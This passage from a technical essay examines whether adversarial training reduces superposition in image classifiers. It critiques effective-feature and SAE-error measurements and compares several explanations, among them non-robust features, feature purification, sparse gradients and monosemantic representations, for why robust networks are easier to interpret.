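The range of perturbation limits on CIFAR-10 is less clear. The attack took 10 steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 0.078. If each attack started from the clean image, limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would all have produced the same attack. The slopes do not fit that range either. The ResNet-18 had a slope of nearly 80 at double width, and the fitted trend implies a slope of about 58 at standard width. Over a range of 0.3, a slope of 58 would mean an 18-fold increase, but the largest increase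 reported for any layer is fourfold. If the limits only went up to 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used with steps of the same size, the increase would be a little under threefold, consistent with the reported figures. The slopes on CIFAR-10 and MNIST would then be on different scales, so comparing them would be meaningless.

More importantly, the paper reports neither clean nor robust accuracy for the adversarially trained models, so we don't know how robust they became or whether all of them learned the task. Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3 to train an MNIST network with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and it collapsed to giving the same answer for every image. The network they trained successfully at that limit had 32 and 64 filters and a further layer of 1,024 neurons, and it classified 98.8% of clean images correctly.

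The narrowest networks of Bereska and colleagues had a single layer of 8 neurons or 8 filters. If some of them collapsed, they would need hardly any features, and F could fall for a reason unrelated to interference. Partial collapse could also lower F, since a network that distinguishes fewer classes needs fewer features. It could explain the three-class results too, if it occurred at a limit of 0.3 but not at 0.1. Reporting accuracy on attacked images would settle this, because collapse would not explain the fall in F if the networks in the scarcity regime still classified those images well.

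### How much the trends rest on

The width trend in ResNet-18 has a reported p-value of 0.004, but the test has two degrees of freedom, which for a straight line means only four widths. The appendix lists eight widths, from 1/16 to 8 times the standard one, while the results cover only 1/4 to 2. The reported R² is 0.929, which in an ordinary regression on four points would give a p-value of about 0.04. The regression gave more weight to more precise measurements, which may explain the difference. The rise across four points is suggestive, but it can't show whether the trend is a smooth curve or a threshold.

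The regressions also pool counts from clean and attacked images, which would be more informative separately. Pooling doubles the number of data points, but two measurements of the same network are not independent, so the stated uncertainty is probably too small. Pooling also mixes changes in the network with changes in its inputs. When the limit is zero, there are no attacked images, so if attacks activate more SAE directions, as Gorton and Lewis found, the slope can rise even when the network's features stay the same.

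Weighting layers by their parameters matters most in ResNet-18. Each stage has twice as many channels as the one before, and a convolution's weights grow with the square of the number of channels, so the number of parameters roughly quadruples from stage to stage. The final stage has about three quarters of the network's parameters. The slope for the whole network mostly reflects that stage, where F rises, and a 50% loss in the first stage barely changes the slope. If every layer counted equally, the width trend would probably be weaker.

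### More features are not always more superposition

Bereska and colleagues present their results as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. If their measure is sound, the results do contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. But a network could gain features and still become less vulnerable, for example because its decision boundary improves. Superposition could still be a cause of its vulnerability both before and after adversarial training.

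The rise in F might not be a rise in superposition. For the adversarial training experiments, the paper gives F relative to its value without adversarial training but does not report whether F exceeds the number of neurons. Suppose a layer of 512 neurons learns to separate two digits using 60 effective features, and adversarial training doubles this to 120, raising F/N from 0.12 to 0.23. Both before and after, the layer has room to give every feature its own perpendicular direction, so the increase need not cause interference.

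Adversarial training raises F in wide networks on easy tasks, which are the networks most likely to have spare dimensions. The late layers of a ten-class ResNet-18 could also have spare dimensions, since a standard network may need only a few features per class there, and even a fourfold increase could leave F below the number of channels. Publishing F/N for each layer would show whether it rose above 1 in any network in the abundance regime. This would still be indirect evidence, because features can overlap even when F/N does not exceed 1, as in the example with 1,000 features and 50 neurons. A direct check would compare the angles between the SAE's most-used directions in the standard and robust networks.

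### Comparison with the ImageNet result

The table sets the experiment on ImageNet by Gorton and Lewis beside the one by Bereska and colleagues.

| | SAE error | Effective features |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes |
| Attacks in training | L2, limits of 1, 3 and 5 | probably L-infinity, limits up to 0.3 on MNIST |
| Clean accuracy of the robust models | 46% to 62% | not reported |
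| SAEs | TopK, 8-fold, same number of active directions for every network | L1, 4-fold, same penalty for every network |
| Activations | standardised for each network | no rescaling described |
| Result of adversarial training | error falls | F rises or falls, depending on task, width and layer |

Task difficulty is the simplest way to reconcile these results. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and much more varied images, so a ResNet-18 trained on it should be in the scarcity regime, where both measures would indicate fewer features. The large loss of clean accuracy in the robust ImageNet models also suggests that they lack capacity. Researchers could test this explanation on the robust ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained at two and four times the usual width, where F should fall less, or even rise.

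Width alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Both experiments use ResNet-18, and the CIFAR-10 version may even be narrower. The appendix of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes a standard version that starts with 64 channels and a variable-width version that starts with 16 channels times the width factor. If the width trend comes from the variable-width version, "standard width" means a quarter of the usual number of channels. Its late layers would then have gained features despite having fewer channels than the ImageNet network, and only the easier task could explain the gain.

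The results agree reasonably well in the early layers, where F falls on CIFAR-10 and SAE error falls on ImageNet. In the late layers, SAE error still falls on ImageNet but F rises on CIFAR-10, so the results conflict.

The conflict could also come from the measures, since SAE error at a fixed number of active directions can fall while F rises. Consider a layer of 20 neurons that represents 10 features in perpendicular directions, 5 of which are active at equal strength on any image. A TopK SAE that can use only two directions at a time misses three of the five and leaves 60% of the activation unexplained. Now suppose that adversarial training replaces these features with 40 more specific ones, only two of which are active on any image. The same SAE, with enough directions to learn all 40, can reconstruct the layer almost perfectly. But F rises from 10 to 40, and the layer now has superposition,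 which it lacked before. If the late layers of robust classifiers change in this way, both experiments' measurements are correct, but Gorton and Lewis are wrong to interpret lower error as less superposition.

Other changes move the two measures in the same direction. If a robust network's features contribute less equally to its activations, both SAE error and F fall. In the earlier example with four perpendicular features, the layer with unequal features has lower SAE error and an F of 3.4, compared with 4 for the other layer, although both represent the same number of features without overlap. If both measures fell in the same layer, it would therefore be weaker evidence than two independent measurements, because one change in how strongly the network uses its features could lower both.

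Neither group calculated the other's measure, though doing so would take little computation. Gorton and Lewis also trained L1 SAEs on the four ImageNet networks, and F needs only the activations of those SAEs. Because they standardised the activations, a fixed penalty would be more comparable between networks. If F falls in every stage on ImageNet, task difficulty probably explains the disagreement. If F rises in the last stage while the error falls, the two measures track different properties, and at least one is a poor proxy for superposition.

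### Interpretability without fewer features

Bereska and colleagues see a problem here for the usual explanation of why robust models are easier to interpret, which is that they have fewer features. If that were the only reason, adversarial training should reduce the feature count everywhere. They suggest that robust networks might replace features people cannot recognise with richer ones closer to what people see, which could raise the total, or that interpretability might improve only in the scarcity regime. They did not measure interpretability in their networks, so their experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

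Elimadi likewise leaves open whether lower superposition in real robust models makes them meaningfully easier to interpret. Networks in the abundance regime are a good test because adversarial training raises their feature count. Researchers could compare a wide two-class network before and after adversarial training, using either images optimised for its neurons or its input gradients. If the robust version is clearly easier to interpret even though its F has doubled, having fewer features can't be the reason.

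That would leave open what happened to the features. Bereska and colleagues propose training one SAE jointly on a standard network and its robust counterpart, so that the same dictionary describes both. Directions active in only one network would show which features adversarial training removed and which it added. The network has replaced its features if the removed ones respond to faint patterns and the added ones to visible shapes, but it has elaborated its existing features if nearly all of them survive and the new ones are variants of them.

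## Other explanations for the clearer features

Adversarial training seems to increase the number of features a layer uses on easy tasks, so having fewer features is probably not the only reason robust networks are easier to interpret. The other possible explanations differ in how many features they predict a layer will have, how much the features' directions will overlap, and how well they will line up with single neurons. Some of the proposed mechanisms would reduce superposition as a side effect, and others would leave it unchanged.

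### Discarding non-robust features

Robust networks' features may look clearer because these networks no longer use patterns that people can't see. This explanation requires that standard networks do use such patterns, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

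$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

For the main experiment, they picked a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and then labeled it as that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now have the label "cat". They picked the target class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other (for example, all dogs became cats and all cats became ships). They trained new classifiers on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

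| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad groups |
|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| attacked, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| attacked, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%, so the small perturbations must contain patterns that predict the correct label of ordinary images.

Some of this accuracy could come from visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh, who found that the attacks leak faint robust features into the images, and that a classifier can get a small amount of accuracy from them in the random version. Superposition would produce this kind of leak. In the pentagon arrangement, 40% of the best attack's squared length falls on the feature it targets, so a new classifier could learn from that part even though the attack works mostly through interference.

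This explanation fails under the fixed rule. A dog photograph with a faint trace of cat is labeled "cat", but a cat photograph, with its full-strength cat features, is labeled "ship". A classifier that relied on visible cat features would therefore call ordinary cats ships and do worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy must come from something else in the perturbations, which is good evidence that standard networks use non-robust features.

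Adversarial attacks do not necessarily all exploit non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer between networks and from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. They accept that adversarial vulnerability can have other causes, and superposition could be one of them.

### What happens when the data contain only robust features

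In a second experiment, which bears more directly on interpretability, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each training image x with a reconstruction from an adversarially trained classifier's representation of x, the same kind of reconstruction that Engstrom and colleagues made. Each reconstruction started from an image chosen at random, independently of x's class. The new images should therefore keep the features that the robust classifier uses, while any other features are unrelated to the label.

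A classifier trained normally on the new images was accurate on the original test images and fairly robust. Images built from a standard classifier instead produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network and the one that supplied the representations had different architectures, so the images were not just encoding the first network's weights.

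The new classifier's robustness is hard to explain if interference is the main source of vulnerability, since ordinary training has no attacks to penalise interference. But a network trained on these images might also have fewer features to pack, and hence less interference. The new classifier was less accurate than the adversarially trained one that supplied the representations, so adversarial training may also remove interference that ordinary training on these images does not. Ilyas and colleagues investigated whether the gap in accuracy could also come from differences between the new training images and the original test images.

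This network would help separate the two explanations. If its saliency maps and feature visualizations were as clear as those of an adversarially trained network, but its SAE error and effective feature count were close to those of a standard network, using features people recognise would be enough to make a network interpretable.

### Dropping features at a fixed width

Adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding non-robust features, so the two explanations are not always alternatives. Elimadi's small networks, which dropped their weakest features, are an example. If n features are unit vectors spread evenly over m dimensions, each one's squared overlaps with all the others add up to n/m − 1. In a layer with 512 neurons and 1,000 features, this sum is 0.95. If adversarial training removes 300 non-robust features and the rest spread out evenly, it falls to 0.37. Removing 30%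 of the features therefore cuts each remaining feature's total squared overlap by about 60%.

If the layer originally had only 200 features, they could all be perpendicular. Dropping 60 of them would then make the neurons and gradients easier to recognise without changing the overlap. Discarding features therefore reduces superposition only when the layer has too many features for all of them to be perpendicular. Otherwise, it is an alternative explanation for the clearer features.

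Even when many features overlap in a layer, it matters which ones are removed. Removing 300 recognisable features would reduce overlap just as much as removing 300 non-robust ones. If superposition is what makes networks hard to interpret, both changes should improve interpretability about equally. Researchers could test this in a small network with known features by choosing which ones to remove and comparing the gradients.

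Adversarial training can also make gradients clearer by using a non-robust feature less, without dropping it. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes of inputs drawn from normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For small L2 limits, they prove (for a slightly relaxed version of the problem) that adversarial training learns the correct mean but replaces the covariance with

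$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where λ generally gets smaller as the limit grows.

Suppose there are two coordinates, with means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate predicts the class better, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. But it is easy to attack, since a shift of 0.2 reduces its mean to zero. The standard classifier's gradient is (1, 20), which is 76 degrees from the line joining the two class means. With adversarial training at λ = 10, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, and the gradient is (0.84, 1.46), which is 49 degrees from that line. The adversarially trained classifier still uses both coordinates, and it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

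### Removing small mixtures from each neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training cleans up a small part of each neuron's weights and mostly doesn't remove features or add new ones.

Their theory starts from images made of features:

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix M are the features' directions. They are perpendicular, and there are as many as there are input dimensions. The vector z gives the strength of each feature, and only about k of the d strengths are non-zero in any image, where k is less than √d. The vector ξ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, with weights $w^\star_j$ of similar size.

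The network has a single hidden layer with somewhat more neurons than features, and each neuron outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold. Every feature could have its own neuron, so the network does not need superposition. Allen-Zhu and Li say they chose perpendicular features so that correlations between features could not explain the result.

They prove that after ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly the form

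$$w_i \approx M_j + \sum_{j'\neq j} c\,\frac{k}{d}\, w^\star_{j'} M_{j'},$$

where c is a constant. The first term is the neuron's own feature. The sum is what they call a dense mixture, a tiny amount of every other feature. The trained network classifies almost every clean image correctly and almost every slightly perturbed image wrongly, even with unlimited training data.

Gradient descent gradually builds up a small mixture of all the features in every neuron. At each step, it moves a neuron's weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the features, weighted by their effect on the label, is such a direction. Clean images contain too few active features at once for the mixture to do noticeable harm, so training on them does not remove it.

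Suppose there are a million features, and each image contains 400 of them at a strength of 0.05, some positive and some negative. With every $w^\star_j$ and c equal to 1, the mixture contains 0.0004 of each feature. On a clean image, it typically changes a neuron's reading by about 0.0004, compared with 0.05 from the neuron's own feature. But the mixture has a million components of this size, so its length is 0.0004 × √1,000,000 = 0.4.

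An attacker who spreads a perturbation of length ε evenly over all the features changes every neuron's reading by about 0.4ε. The 400 active neurons all shift the output in the same direction, so it changes by about 160ε. Without the mixture, the best attack on the active neurons changes the output by only 20ε. The mixture therefore makes the output eight times as sensitive to attack, even though it is almost undetectable on clean images.

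The mixture also ruins the saliency map. In this example, features that are not in the image account for 98% of the squared length of the classifier's gradient. Without the mixture, the 400 features in the image would account for all of it. Removing the mixture would therefore change the map from noise to a picture of the image's contents, without changing any neuron's main feature.

The change to a single neuron is much smaller. The mixture makes up only 14% of the squared length of a neuron's weights, so an image of those weights would show the main feature fairly clearly even before adversarial training. Visualizations of single neurons in standard networks are less clear than that, so to explain them, the mixtures in real networks would have to be larger than in the theory or build up over many layers.

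### How purification relates to superposition

Adversarial training makes the cleanly trained network robust to every perturbation within the limit. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the total squared change in the weights is a vanishingly small fraction of the weights' squared length.

In the example with a million features, the weights of any two neurons have a cosine similarity of 0.14 before purification and 0 after it. The layer represents the same number of features in both cases and always had room for all of them, so the overlap was interference without superposition. Removing such interference would make a network more robust and its gradients cleaner without changing the number of features per dimension.

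Purification hardly changes neurons' responses to clean images, so the photographs that activate a neuron most should stay the same. This fits the human experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which adversarial training made visualizations much more useful to people but barely changed how useful photographs were. SAE error on clean images should also barely change, so purification as the theory describes it does not explain why Gorton and Lewis found lower SAE error in robust ResNet-18s.

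Purification alone also can't explain the drop in clean accuracy. In the theory, the network is almost perfectly accurate on clean images both before and after adversarial training. But the ResNet-34 that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93.9% of clean images correctly after ordinary training, 82.3% after adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and 71.6% with a limit of 8/255. Starting from the cleanly trained weights made little difference (73.7% at 8/255). Giving up useful non-robust features would account for the loss. Purification also doesn't fully explain the shift from dog detectors to sky detectors that Chen and colleagues found, because purified neurons keep their main feature.

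### Experiments on purification

To test the theory on real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compared neurons' weights before and after adversarial training, using the absolute value of the cosine similarity. For ResNet-34 they studied one layer at a time:

1. Train the whole network adversarially.
2. Freeze the layers below the chosen one, and reset the chosen layer and everything above it to random weights.
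3. Train the reset layers on clean images.
4. Train the same layers adversarially.

Most neurons moved far from their random starting weights in step 3 but stayed close to their cleanly trained weights in step 4. The paper's examples of low and high similarity are 0.2 and 0.8. After step 3, the network was over 80% accurate on clean images but had 0% robust accuracy, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. After step 4, its clean accuracy was over 65% and its robust accuracy was over 42%.

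A cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a large change, because 36% of the new weights' squared length then lies outside the old direction. The weights also stayed close partly because Allen-Zhu and Li stopped step 4 as soon as accuracy matched that of the network from step 1. They explain that with longer training, neurons might change too much and could even swap places. The closeness of the weights is also weak evidence about networks trained adversarially from random weights, such as those of Salman and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training to prevent the mixtures from forming in those networks.

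The other experiments, which do not depend on matching neurons, involved reconstructing images as sparse combinations of a layer's weights. Reconstructions needed fewer active components with robust networks' weights than with standard networks' weights. In AlexNet, the robust first-layer filters could reconstruct images with an average of about 4% of the components active. Adversarial perturbations of robust networks looked more like real images and needed sparser combinations than perturbations of standard networks.

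Sparser reconstruction measures something different from the lower SAE error of Gorton and Lewis, because it reconstructs the image using the weights as components. Robust filters could give sparser reconstructions just because they are smoother, a property Chen and colleagues found in AlexNet.

### Sparser gradients

Adversarial training can also act as a sparsity penalty. An L-infinity attack on a linear classifier acts like the L1 penalty in an SAE. It pushes small weights to exactly zero, which is why the weak coordinates disappeared in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues.

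Whether adversarial training drops weakly predictive coordinates depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Suppose two coordinates have means of 1 and 0.3 in the direction of the correct label. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.4, adversarial training drops the second coordinate because the limit is larger than its mean. Under an L2 limit of 0.4, the attack reduces the margin by 0.4 times the length of the weight vector. For a given length, the worst-case margin is largest when the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.3, so both coordinates stay in use.

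The penalty could therefore explain why gradients concentrate on a few pixels in networks trained with L-infinity attacks, but it implies nothing about how many features a hidden layer represents or how they overlap. It also can't be the whole explanation for clear features, because Engstrom and colleagues produced recognisable visualizations from networks trained with L2 attacks.

Salman and colleagues released ResNet-50s trained with an L2 limit of 3 and with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. These would allow a direct comparison because their clean accuracy is almost the same. If sparsity matters, the L-infinity network's saliency maps should have fewer bright pixels and be easier to recognise.

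### Features of a different kind

Adversarial training also changes what networks detect. Chen and colleagues found that their robust networks relied more on shape and had more detectors for simple things such as colours. People easily recognise outlines and plain colours, so networks that rely on them would look more interpretable however many features they represent.

The ResNet-50 trained on images with scrambled textures showed similar changes in its detectors without adversarial training, so it could help to isolate the effect of a shift towards shape and colour. If its saliency maps and visualizations look like those of a standard network, that shift is not enough to make a network clearer. If they look like those of a robust network, a network can become clearer without adversarial pressure to reduce interference.

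The off-manifold robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe is another possible explanation. Like purification, it could clean up a network's gradients without changing its features on clean images.

### Making neurons monosemantic directly

Researchers can also reverse the question by making neurons more monosemantic and checking whether the network becomes more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, started with ResNet-18s trained by SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. They compared these with two more monosemantic versions:

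- **Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL)** trains a new network in the same way but sets negative outputs to zero. Most images then activate few output dimensions, and each dimension responds almost only to images from one class.
- **A TopK SAE** leaves the SimCLR network as it is and rewrites its output. The SAE has 2,048 directions, of which 256 are active on any image.

They then froze each representation and trained a linear classifier on it, sometimes with random wrong labels on 90% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on test images with correct labels.

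| Representation | ImageNet-100, correct labels | ImageNet-100, 90% wrong | CIFAR-100, correct labels | CIFAR-100, 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.8% | 34.4% | 54.5% | 35.7% |
| SAE | 66.2% | 45.9% | 54.4% | 39.1% |
| NCL | 66.7% | 48.1% | 52.8% | 44.9% |

The monosemantic versions were about as accurate with correct labels and clearly more accurate with wrong ones. They also did better on ImageNet-100 images with random noise, on sketches and on stylised photographs. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on 10% of the training images, keeping the outputs non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points.

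None of these tests is a worst-case attack. Random noise exploits interference far less than an attack does, and a wrong label does not change the image. The results therefore do not show that monosemantic neurons make a network adversarially robust.

The SAE result helps separate alignment from superposition. The SAE changes only the form in which the linear classifier receives the network's features, and leaves the features and their overlap as they were. If this change alone improves accuracy with wrong labels, the benefit comes from features that line up with single dimensions. NCL trains a new network, so it could change the features, their overlap and their alignment all at once.

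Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory, based on two features that have to share one dimension. Each feature is zero 20% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the label depends on which is larger. The monosemantic representation keeps only $x_1$, while the polysemantic one stores the difference $x_1 - x_2$. To compare them, they use

$$J = \frac{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}{\sigma_0\sigma_1},$$

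where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average values for the two labels, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for the monosemantic representation and 10.2 for the polysemantic one. When at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic representation has the higher J.

But J depends on the scale of the representation. Dividing a representation by 2 halves the numerator and divides the denominator by 4, so J doubles, although a linear classifier would do exactly as well as before. If we square the numerator to remove this dependence, the polysemantic representation scores higher even with 40% wrong labels (about 0.11 against 0.06).

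The sign of $x_1 - x_2$ always gives the correct label, while the best threshold on $x_1$ alone is right only 77% of the time. Random label errors below 50% do not move the best threshold, so in this example the polysemantic representation is better at all of those noise levels, given enough data. The experiments may still show a real benefit of monosemantic features, but the theory doesn't explain it.

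A more relevant experiment would run PGD against all three representations and compare the networks' gradients. If the NCL network had cleaner gradients and resisted attacks better without being trained on adversarial images, then aligning features with neurons could be part of what adversarial training does.

### Deep, narrow networks

One objection to the superposition account comes from some evidence that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. A narrow layer has fewer dimensions for its features, so it should need more superposition. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, the deep, narrow networks should be less robust.

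If a narrow layer and a wide layer carry the same amount of information about the image, the narrow one has to fit more of it into each neuron. This is true even when the narrow network is deep enough to have as many neurons in total as the wide one. The two networks could therefore differ in superposition even if they have the same number of neurons and learn the same features.

Which side is right depends on how networks divide features across layers. A wide fully connected network with 4 layers of 512 neurons has about as many weights as a narrow one with 16 layers of 256 neurons, but half as many neurons (2,048 against 4,096). If every layer represents the same 1,000 features, the wide network has 2.0 features per dimension and the narrow one has 3.9. If each network spreads 4,000 features evenly over its layers, the wide network still has 2.0, but the narrow one has 1.0.

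Real classifiers probably do some of both. Some layers compute new features, but later layers also need many of the features that earlier layers computed, and a ResNet's skip connections carry them forward. To settle this, researchers would have to estimate superposition in robust networks of both shapes, because counting neurons isn't enough.

Even if narrow networks do have more superposition, the objection is mainly about vulnerability. Extra depth could help a network compute the more complicated decision boundary that Mądry and colleagues expect robust classifiers to need, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from extra interference. To test the link with interpretability, researchers would also need to compare how clear the two networks' gradients and neurons are.

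### Predictions of each explanation

The table compares a robust network with a standard one of the same width.

| Explanation | Number of features | Overlap between features | Alignment with neurons | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks penalise interference | same or lower | lower | may improve as the layer becomes less crowded | larger effect in crowded layers |
| The network discards non-robust features | lower, unless others replace them | lower if the layer was crowded | no prediction | clean accuracy falls, and the missing features are ones people can't recognise |
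| Training removes dense mixtures | same | lower, even in a layer with room for every feature | nearly the same | the same photographs activate each neuron, and SAE error on clean images barely changes |
| L-infinity attacks make gradients sparse | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | L-infinity networks have sparser gradients than L2 networks |
| The network relies on shapes and simple features | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | training on altered textures has similar effects |
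| The network ignores off-manifold directions | same | same on natural images | same | gradients change much more than activations on photographs |
| Features line up with neurons | same | same | better | single neurons become clearer than random directions |
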